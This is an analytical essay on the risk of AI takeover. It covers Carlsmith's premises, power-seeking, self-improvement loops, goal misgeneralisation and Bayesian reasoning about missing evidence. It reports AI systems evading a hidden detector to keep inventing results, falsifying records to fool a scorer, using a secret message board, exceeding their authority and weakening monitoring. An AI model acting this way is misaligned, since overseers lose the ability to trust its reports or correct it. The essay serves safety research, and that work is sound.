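Carlsmith divided the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion.

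| Premise | Probability | Where the two phenomena enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Recursive self-improvement could bring this forward |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Neither |
| 3. Systems that will not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Goal misgeneralisation is one reason, wrong rewards another |
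| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | A wrong goal contributes but is not enough |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Recursive self-improvement could leave less time to respond |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Neither |

Multiplying the six numbers gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

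or about 5%. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He called the numbers unstable, and high and low values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

If proving goal misgeneralisation impossible lowered premise 3 from 40% to 20%, Carlsmith's total would fall by half, to about 2.6%. It would fall to zero only if developers could also guarantee correct rewards. Ruling out recursive self-improvement would lower premises 1 and 5 by some amount, but Carlsmith had not assumed that it would happen.

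The method could make the estimate too low or too high. People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more premises tends to produce a lower overall probability. Catastrophe could also happen in ways the six premises leave out, and Carlsmith deliberately excluded cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. But he also noted that the people he discussed these issues with most were heavily selected for being worried about them, which could have raised his estimate.

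### What a wrong goal and great ability leave out

A very capable system with a wrong goal might do only limited damage. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of them. This could do serious harm, but the system would be far more dangerous if it also broke into other computers to plan its work better or stopped engineers from taking it off the grid. To act in these ways, it would need aims that reward such behaviour, a tendency to seek power, and a way to avoid correction.

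Without long-term aims, a model has little reason to plan for years or to behave well for months in order to win trust. The CoinRun agent's goal was wrong, but it extended only to the end of the level. Developers could try to keep aims short-term, though Carlsmith doubts that this will be enough. Customers will want AI to run factories and companies, and training on tasks with many steps seems likely to produce longer-term aims by default.

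Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any long-term aim gives a system reason to seek power. Carlsmith's example is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek. The agents were rewarded only for staying hidden or for seeing the hiders, yet they learned to take control of the game's blocks and ramps. But the game was simple, and its designers had not tried to discourage such behaviour.

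Carlsmith considers the objection that many people do not pursue power. He replies that they often lack easy opportunities. Few people will devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A better objection, which he takes seriously, is that developers will train systems not to seek power, whereas evolution never did this with humans. A system might then not consider plans to gain power, even if its goal was wrong in other ways. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading attempts to prove that AI agents will tend to seek power face five challenges. His criticism weakens the formal case for instrumental convergence, but the informal argument that power is useful does not depend on the theorems.

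A system that seeks power may fail to gain or keep it. Developers may notice it trying to open a bank account, for example, and shut it down. To gain new abilities, it may need more computing power and slow experiments in the real world. It may also face well-defended institutions with their own AI. Carlsmith expects early failures to provide warnings, but he thinks more capable systems will better predict which misbehaviour people will detect. Warnings could therefore become rarer as the danger grows.

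*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's description of how a capable system might resist correction. It could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between people. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might be unable to tell whether AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. This is a plausible use of great persuasive skill, but Christiano was not describing an existing system.

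### Do self-improvement loops weaken safety?

A takeover does not require both phenomena, but they could make each other worse. A self-improvement loop that selects only for performance may gradually remove safe behaviour that lowers performance. If each round made a model 5% less likely to refuse harmful requests, after 20 rounds it would refuse about 36% as often as it did at the start. Whether real losses build up this way is an empirical question.

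Pu and colleagues' 2026 survey of trustworthy self-improvement describes several relevant experiments. In one, a web agent kept the same model but stored memories of its past work. Memories of harmless tasks it had carried out made it more likely to take unsafe actions. Memories of refusals made it safer, but also led it to refuse legitimate requests. Another study, SEABench, stress-tested agents with self-improving harnesses and found that better task performance could come with later safety failures.

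The clearest case of an inherited fault comes from Hyperagents, whose agents can edit the procedure that improves them. Researchers planted tasks in its benchmark that used self-signed certificates, which do not come from a trusted authority. The improver then added a permanent instruction to skip checking whether a website is genuine. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The experiment shows that a fault can outlast the feedback that caused it, but because the attack was deliberate, we can't tell from it how often such faults arise by accident.

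A self-improvement loop can also damage its own safeguards. In a test with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent was supposed to stop inventing the results of tools it had not used. Instead, it removed the records that a hidden detector relied on and kept inventing results. In another system, the evaluator and the agent's skills developed together, and without fixed reference points the evaluator ended up passing almost everything.

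Other loops have preserved or improved safety. SIGMA trained a model on tasks based on written rules of behaviour. After one round, the model did better on safety tests and kept its general abilities. ReSI selects the version with the largest safety gain, provided that it still follows instructions and helps with harmless requests. Its four test models each went through one to three accepted rounds. In AIDE², reward hacking fell although nobody had selected for this. The second round of RSI Arena made some models safer and one much less safe. Self-improvement can therefore make models more or less safe, and much depends on what the loop tests before it keeps a change.

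Nearly all this evidence concerns safety training or single instructions, not goals. An agent that skips a certificate check has inherited an unsafe behaviour, but it does not necessarily have a new goal. Pu and colleagues found little evidence on systems that revise their own improver and then use it again, where lasting changes of goal would matter most. There is also a theoretical reason to expect goals to remain stable. An agent that has a goal and understands its situation has an incentive to keep that goal, because a successor with a different one would not pursue it. This incentive would preserve a wrong goal as effectively as a right one, and Agent-4's plan to shape its successor in *AI 2027* follows the same logic.

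Company training may contain similar loops that nobody planned. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the Hugging Face incident, argues that OpenAI was training models while agents were using their secret message board, so misbehaviour fed back into training. It concedes that outsiders lack the details to know what happened. OpenAI found that training rewarded some improvised channels, which makes this feedback plausible but does not show how much it affected later models.

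### Assessments in late 2026

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, considered it a major warning. In August 2026 she wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought frontier agents could probably set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within another six months. In the path to takeover she sketched from there, the agents weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, while the company hands over more of its work to them. Governments and armies then come to depend on systems that the hidden group controls.

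Cotra's six months refers only to the first step. The path requires little that is specific to either phenomenon. A model could acquire the wrong goal from gaming a scorer, and the company could build better models through normal development, though automated research would speed this up. The path does require persistent aims, but the agents in the incident tried to falsify their records to fool the scorer, not to keep power. Cotra's "halfway" is a judgement about scale, cooperation and deception, which have no agreed measure.

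Christiano opened his first Hinton Lecture by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and people who wanted to stop them would be powerless (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A few days later he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

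These estimates are striking because Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). They also rely more on recursive self-improvement than his 2019 essay did. In Patel's interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and describes a rapid intelligence explosion as a way to lose control. Evidence against such an explosion should therefore lower his figure for the coming year considerably, but it would have less effect on the risk from slower progress. The percentages are personal judgements, not the output of a tested model.

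In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They also distinguish ability from power, arguing that a system gains power only if people give it access or fail to protect what it could reach. People can limit its permissions, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important decisions before a company trusted it with important ones.

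This argument can hold even if both phenomena occur, because it is about whether faults in AI would lead to lasting control. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises are most open to doubt on that point. It is more persuasive about hospitals and governments than about AI companies, which adopt their own models quickly and give them access to the code for the next ones. In the Hugging Face incident, agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. Slow adoption elsewhere would make the last steps of Cotra's path harder but would do little to prevent the first.

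## What present evidence, or its absence, says about future systems

The sceptical argument's step from "nobody has seen it" to "it is not a real danger" depends on its third premise, that people would have seen a real danger by now. Researchers have seen goal misgeneralisation in small agents, and the later improver did better in most of the few matched swap tests. But no experiment has demonstrated compounding self-improvement, and there is no known case of a powerful system doing catastrophic harm because it learned a wrong goal from correct feedback. How much the absence of either matters depends on how likely anyone was to notice it if it had happened.

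### How much a missing sighting counts

Failing to observe something counts against a hypothesis only as far as the hypothesis predicted that we would observe it. Bayes' rule makes this exact. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 30% means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. After a search that finds nothing,

new odds = old odds × P(no sighting if true) / P(no sighting if false).

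Suppose the hypothesis is that a phenomenon will appear in AI systems much stronger than today's, and nobody has seen it yet. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this absence if the hypothesis is true, *q*, divided by its probability if the phenomenon will never appear. The second probability is 1, ignoring false alarms, because nobody can have seen something that never appears. The ratio therefore equals *q*, the probability that nobody would have seen the phenomenon by now even if it will appear later.

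| *q* | New odds | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

The starting figure of 30% is only an example. The third premise amounts to the claim that *q* is close to zero.

For a sighting, today's systems must be advanced enough to show the phenomenon, somebody must look for it in the right way, and the result must become public. If these conditions have probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, each assuming the ones before it, then

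*q* = 1 − *a* × *b* × *c*.

If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, *q* is 0.9. Lowering it to about 0.2 requires probabilities such as 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9. One low probability keeps *q* high, so the third premise holds only if all three are high.

### Compounding self-improvement

Feedback between AI and AI research could be growing towards an explosion and still look ordinary today. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong it would have to be for progress to keep speeding up without any more chips or researchers. This corresponds to *r* above 1 in the growth model, and it is what the fast takeover scenarios need. Their calculation follows the loop round once:

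1. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points.
2. The better model makes research more productive.
3. The extra research makes algorithms more efficient. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so efficiency seems to grow about as fast as research effort.

The loop sustains itself if the 6.5 points make research at least 2.7 times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as their survey answers suggest, productivity rose by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

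On these figures, we would not expect to have seen a self-sustaining acceleration yet, whether or not one is coming. But the figures are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the same survey answers would put the loop above it.

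Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides the feedback into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of computing on those tasks. Growth in only one of them does not lead to an explosion. Without greater capability, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress, and without greater efficiency, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks. An explosion requires each doubling of total research to more than double both capability and efficiency.

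Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 doublings for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Of the simulations that drew values from these ranges, 49% led to an explosion. That share rose from zero among simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress to 85% among those with the fastest fifth. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback has been so far, whereas Tadepalli projects where the trends lead, so an explosion could be about as likely as not in the long run even if it has not begun.

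The 49% figure leaves out an important obstacle. Tadepalli's model includes the computing needed to run automated researchers, but not the computing they would need for training and experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well extra labour can replace computing. In its baseline model, labour replaces computing well, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion, though it might if progress depends on experiments at the largest scale.

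Few researchers have properly tested for compounding, which would take a series of matched swap tests to show. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that only four of the 26 studies that claim a better improver ran even one such test.

A company could notice its own research speeding up without a swap test, but outsiders might not hear of it. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't say what the share was. Outsiders could also miss an acceleration if AI at first got rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work, because it would then have little effect on the economy.

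A very large acceleration would be hard to hide, since customers would notice much better models. A reasonable value for *q* is perhaps between 0.7 and 0.95, which would lower a belief of 30% to between 23% and 29%. The "sixty years" without an explosion that El Louadi counts add very little evidence, because for nearly all of that time no AI system could do AI research.

### Dangerous goal misgeneralisation

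A wrong goal can lead to catastrophe only if the system can plan over long periods, act on a large scale and withstand correction. The agents in CoinRun could do none of this. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could break into another company's systems, but they were trying to satisfy a scorer, not to keep power. If today's systems cannot yet cause a catastrophe, the fact that none has occurred is little evidence about stronger systems. Ngo and colleagues add that new abilities sometimes appear in neural networks with little warning, so the first signs of danger may come only shortly before the danger itself.

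Smaller harms are a better test because today's agents can clearly cause them. But the harm is easier to see than its cause. Outsiders cannot tell, for instance, whether the Hugging Face incident involved goal misgeneralisation. The record may therefore already contain a serious case that was labelled as something else.

A test that finds no misbehaviour is less informative if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment with digital organisms, small programs that evolve inside a computer. The organisms evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, stopped their unwanted behaviour, and resumed it afterwards. Like Carlsmith, Ngo and colleagues warn that penalising a model's misbehaviour may only make it subtler.

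Concealment would better explain a lack of observed plans to gain power in future models than it does in current ones. The agents in the Hugging Face incident openly wrote that they were exceeding their authority. Models this careless would probably also reveal a lasting plan to gain power. The lack of such cases is therefore fairly good evidence that current models do not commonly have such plans, but much weaker evidence about models that are better at hiding them.

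The absence of a completed AI takeover from the record is almost no evidence about the danger of a future one. People might not survive a takeover or be free to write about it, so anyone able to look would find no record of one. Failed attempts, however, would leave witnesses. If systems became much more capable and no attempt ever came to light, that would be evidence against the danger.

### What each side should have predicted

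Sceptics can reply that a hypothesis predicts nothing if its defenders can explain away any lack of evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this objection to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, and argues that they offer no theory that data could falsify. It asks only that their predictions follow from a theory supported by evidence, not that they produce a hostile superintelligence.

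The complaint is fair when people keep *q* near 1 whatever happens. Explanations for missing evidence should also become less convincing as years pass without any. If the chance of seeing nothing when the hypothesis is true is 0.9 each year, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing nothing for ten years is 0.9^10, or 0.35. A 30% belief in the hypothesis would then fall to 13%. It should fall faster if AI keeps improving, because stronger systems ought to be more likely to show the phenomenon.

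The worry that systems would learn the wrong goals led to a prediction that could have failed. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a hypothetical agent that runs to red objects instead of doors. By 2022, experiments had found real agents that failed in a similar way, which showed that correct rewards do not always produce the right goal.

Some forecasts about self-improvement are also specific enough to be proved wrong. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 skilled forecasters gave a median probability of 8% that effective computing would grow three times as fast by 2029, while experts gave 20%. Effective computing combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. If nothing like this has happened by 2029,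 Clark's view should lose credibility.

Sceptics who hold that a real danger would have appeared by now should also make predictions, including how capable a system must be before its good behaviour counts as evidence of safety. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had been agreeing that human-level AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One said that a robot could not put away the dishes without breaking any. The other said that AI could not score 80% to 90% on a language test where the best result was then 50% to 60%. Within months, a new method scored about 70% on that test.

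### Would there be a clear warning?

The panel story comes from Yudkowsky's (2017) *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay about whether people can safely wait for better evidence. The essay begins with an experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students with company were afraid of looking foolish. An alarm may be a less reliable sign of fire than visible smoke, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment.

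He expected no such alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. His reasons include the following:

- Even leading inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw the first one in 1942.
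- A breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know. Everyone else may still think it is decades off while it is happening.
- Researchers judge difficulty by today's tools, although in a few years better tools may make the same work easy.
- People can always explain a sign away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought.

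Yudkowsky chose his historical examples because the experts were wrong, and he concedes that people also said "fifty years" when the breakthrough really was fifty years away. If experts are as doubtful when a breakthrough is near as when it is far off, their doubts have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are not evidence for or against an early breakthrough. One reader of the essay replied that absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence.

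Another reader compared the wait to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the 1 comes up. But this assumes that the die has a 1. If someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it has none, 20 rolls without a 1 should lower their confidence that it has one from 50% to 26%, because a normal die goes 20 rolls without a 1 only about 36% of the time. A long wait may therefore be evidence about whether something can happen at all, even if it is no evidence about how soon.

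The essay makes a good case for preparing before the evidence is conclusive. It concerns the arrival of general intelligence rather than self-improvement or wrong goals, and it does not show that AI is dangerous. The Hugging Face incident fits its prediction that any warning sign will be open to dispute. Cotra took the incident as a major warning, but outsiders cannot establish which kind of failure it was.

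### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

People can also doubt an intelligence explosion without relying on missing sightings, if they have reason to give it a low probability from the start. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons for doubt:

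1. Growth of this kind is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often slows. A well-known model from 1960 had the human population becoming infinite by 2026.
2. Good ideas become harder to find, like fish in a pond after someone has caught the easy ones. Each billion dollars of research produced over forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
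3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Physical limits get in the way. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing has brought only steady, linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

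Thorstad also examines Bostrom's argument for an explosion. In Bostrom's model,

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If a system of intelligence *I* supplies effort in proportion to *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom instead supposed that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. The rate is then proportional to *I*², which is *r* = 2 in the growth model, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

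Bostrom supported this assumption by imagining that computers had doubled in ability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since the research needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's argument because it means that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, rose.

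However, the same figures show that diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, an 18-fold rise. By Cunningham and colleagues' measure, the return to research was therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If chips had done the research themselves, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, effort would have grown much faster than the problems got harder.

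Thorstad's fifth reason is the natural response, since doubling the number of transistors does not make a researcher twice as good. Many defenders of an explosion accept that ideas get harder to find, so the disagreement is more about how much research ability each technical gain brings. This matters a great deal for AI software because the estimated return is close to 1.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, defend both the strong hypothesis and a weaker one, which they argue has better arguments behind it, faces weaker objections and is nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety. Defending the weaker hypothesis seems the most reasonable response to Thorstad,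 because his arguments are strongest against growth through many orders of magnitude, and a much smaller jump could get an AI company into serious trouble.

If Thorstad is right, people who predict catastrophe without an intelligence explosion also have more to prove. They have to explain how AI could gain lasting control when rivals and governments have time to react, and how ordinary abilities such as hacking could permanently damage humanity as a whole.

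His arguments affect the starting probability, not *q*. Someone they persuade to start at 5% instead of 30% would end at 4.5% if *q* is 0.9 and at 1% if it is 0.2. That person has good reason to think an explosion unlikely, but mostly because of economics and the history of technology rather than because nobody has seen one.

### From small failures to catastrophe

Inferring a future catastrophe from a failure in a game also requires care, because small agents would probably run to walls and corners whether or not large systems ever became dangerous. Suppose the CoinRun result was certain if dangerous misgeneralisation lies ahead, and had an 80% chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.8, or 1.25, which raises a 30% belief that dangerous misgeneralisation lies ahead to only 35%. Shah and colleagues connect their experiments to catastrophic risk through hypothetical stories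 about more capable systems, which show how a catastrophe could happen but not how probable it is.

Ngo and colleagues explain why wrong goals may persist even as AI gets better at everything. They consider a system that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those results. If the scores are wrong, better predictions make the system more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

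Suppose a delivery robot scores routes only by speed, although its owners also want it to stay out of people's gardens. It does no harm while its map shows only roads, but it starts driving through flower beds when a better map adds short cuts.

The argument is sound if the error in the goal remains while predictions improve, but training that improves predictions often improves the goal too. Mishra and colleagues' larger Qwen models mostly avoided the habit of choosing option A, although a larger model from another family did not. Greater ability therefore makes an existing wrong goal more harmful, but its effect on how often wrong goals arise needs to be measured separately.

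#### Counting possible goals

Some people use counting arguments to try to show that wrong goals are likely. According to *Counting arguments in AI safety*, such an argument starts from a space with many more Xs than Ys and concludes that an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. The argument about scheming is that training should usually produce a schemer, because a schemer could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, while a model that is not scheming must have one of a few harmless goals.

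In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning gives a false prediction about neural networks in general. A network that generalises has to give the right answers on new data, whereas one that has only memorised its training data can give any answers there. There are therefore many more ways to memorise than to generalise, so if we went by counting, we would expect networks to fail on new data. In practice, large networks often generalise well. Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely.

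The chance that a system learns the intended goal depends on how strongly training favours that goal, as well as on how many goals fit the training. Suppose 1,000 goals fit equally well, and only one is intended. If all are equally likely, the chance that the system learns the intended goal is 0.1%. If training makes the intended goal 1,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance is 1,000/1,999, or about 50%.

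Some defenders of counting arguments reply that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. A proper count would cover the internal programs that a network might learn, and simple programs could take up so much of that space that the count would no longer predict memorisation. This may be right, but nobody understands the space of networks well enough to do the count. Another reply is that networks generalise well partly because engineers repeatedly ran into memorisation and found ways to prevent it. Engineers may not yet have comparable methods for preventing wrong goals.

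Belrose and Pope are right that counting alone gives no probability. Brown and Young could usually predict from an agent's training history which object it would prefer, which would have been impossible if training picked goals at random. But the agents also kept old goals that their latest training did not require. Counting still supports the more modest conclusion that good behaviour in training does not by itself establish which goal a system has learned.

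#### Failures that more varied training can fix

More varied training was often enough to correct the goal in small agents such as the CoinRun agents and the shield collector. Large language models train on far more varied material than any game provides, so they may avoid many such mistakes without special help.

The fix that worked for small agents may not be reliable for models used in the real world, because the researchers already knew which feature to vary, and a model in the real world meets many features that nobody thought about. Suppose 500 features never vary in a model's training, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful proxy goal. The chance of at least one such goal is about 39%. If the chance for each feature is 1 in 10,000, it is about 5%. We cannot determine from experiments on chosen examples which figure is closer to the truth.

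Some situations are also hard to include in training. Developers cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to take control of a company's computers to see what it does. They can simulate one, but a model that recognises the simulation may learn only how to behave in simulations. The easy fixes in games are therefore good evidence that developers can correct proxies they know about and can reproduce, but weak evidence about the rare, high-stakes situations in takeover scenarios.

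### Observations that would change the odds

The most useful measurements are ones whose results could count in either direction.

| What to measure | Result that should increase concern | Result that should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap tests over many generations of improver | Each new improver's advantage is larger than the last | The advantage levels off or shrinks |
| Efficiency progress in the leading companies' models | Returns clearly above 1 | Returns clearly below 1 |
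| The pace of AI progress when growth in chips and staff slows | Progress keeps speeding up | Progress slows too |
| Capable models with known, correct feedback, after researchers change features that never varied in training | Wrong goals are common, and more so in abler models | Wrong goals are rare, and rarer in abler models |
| Long projects that models take for ordinary work | A model keeps pursuing an unintended aim and resists correction | Models accept correction, even when it stops them from finishing |

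The rate of efficiency progress may be the best thing to measure first. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, while knowing all his other inputs together would remove 24%. Companies could also provide helpful information with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

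A brief acceleration should count as weaker evidence than a sustained one. AI may quickly improve the parts of model development that are easy to check, then reach the limit of how far they can be improved. For example, code that already uses chips at 50% of their maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and for a few months one might look just like the start of an intelligence explosion.

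Both sides would also need to state their probabilities before the results come in. Suppose people who expect an explosion put the chance of growing swap-test gains within three years at 50%, and sceptics put it at 5%. The odds of an explosion should then rise tenfold if the gains appear, and fall by about half (0.5/0.95) if they do not.
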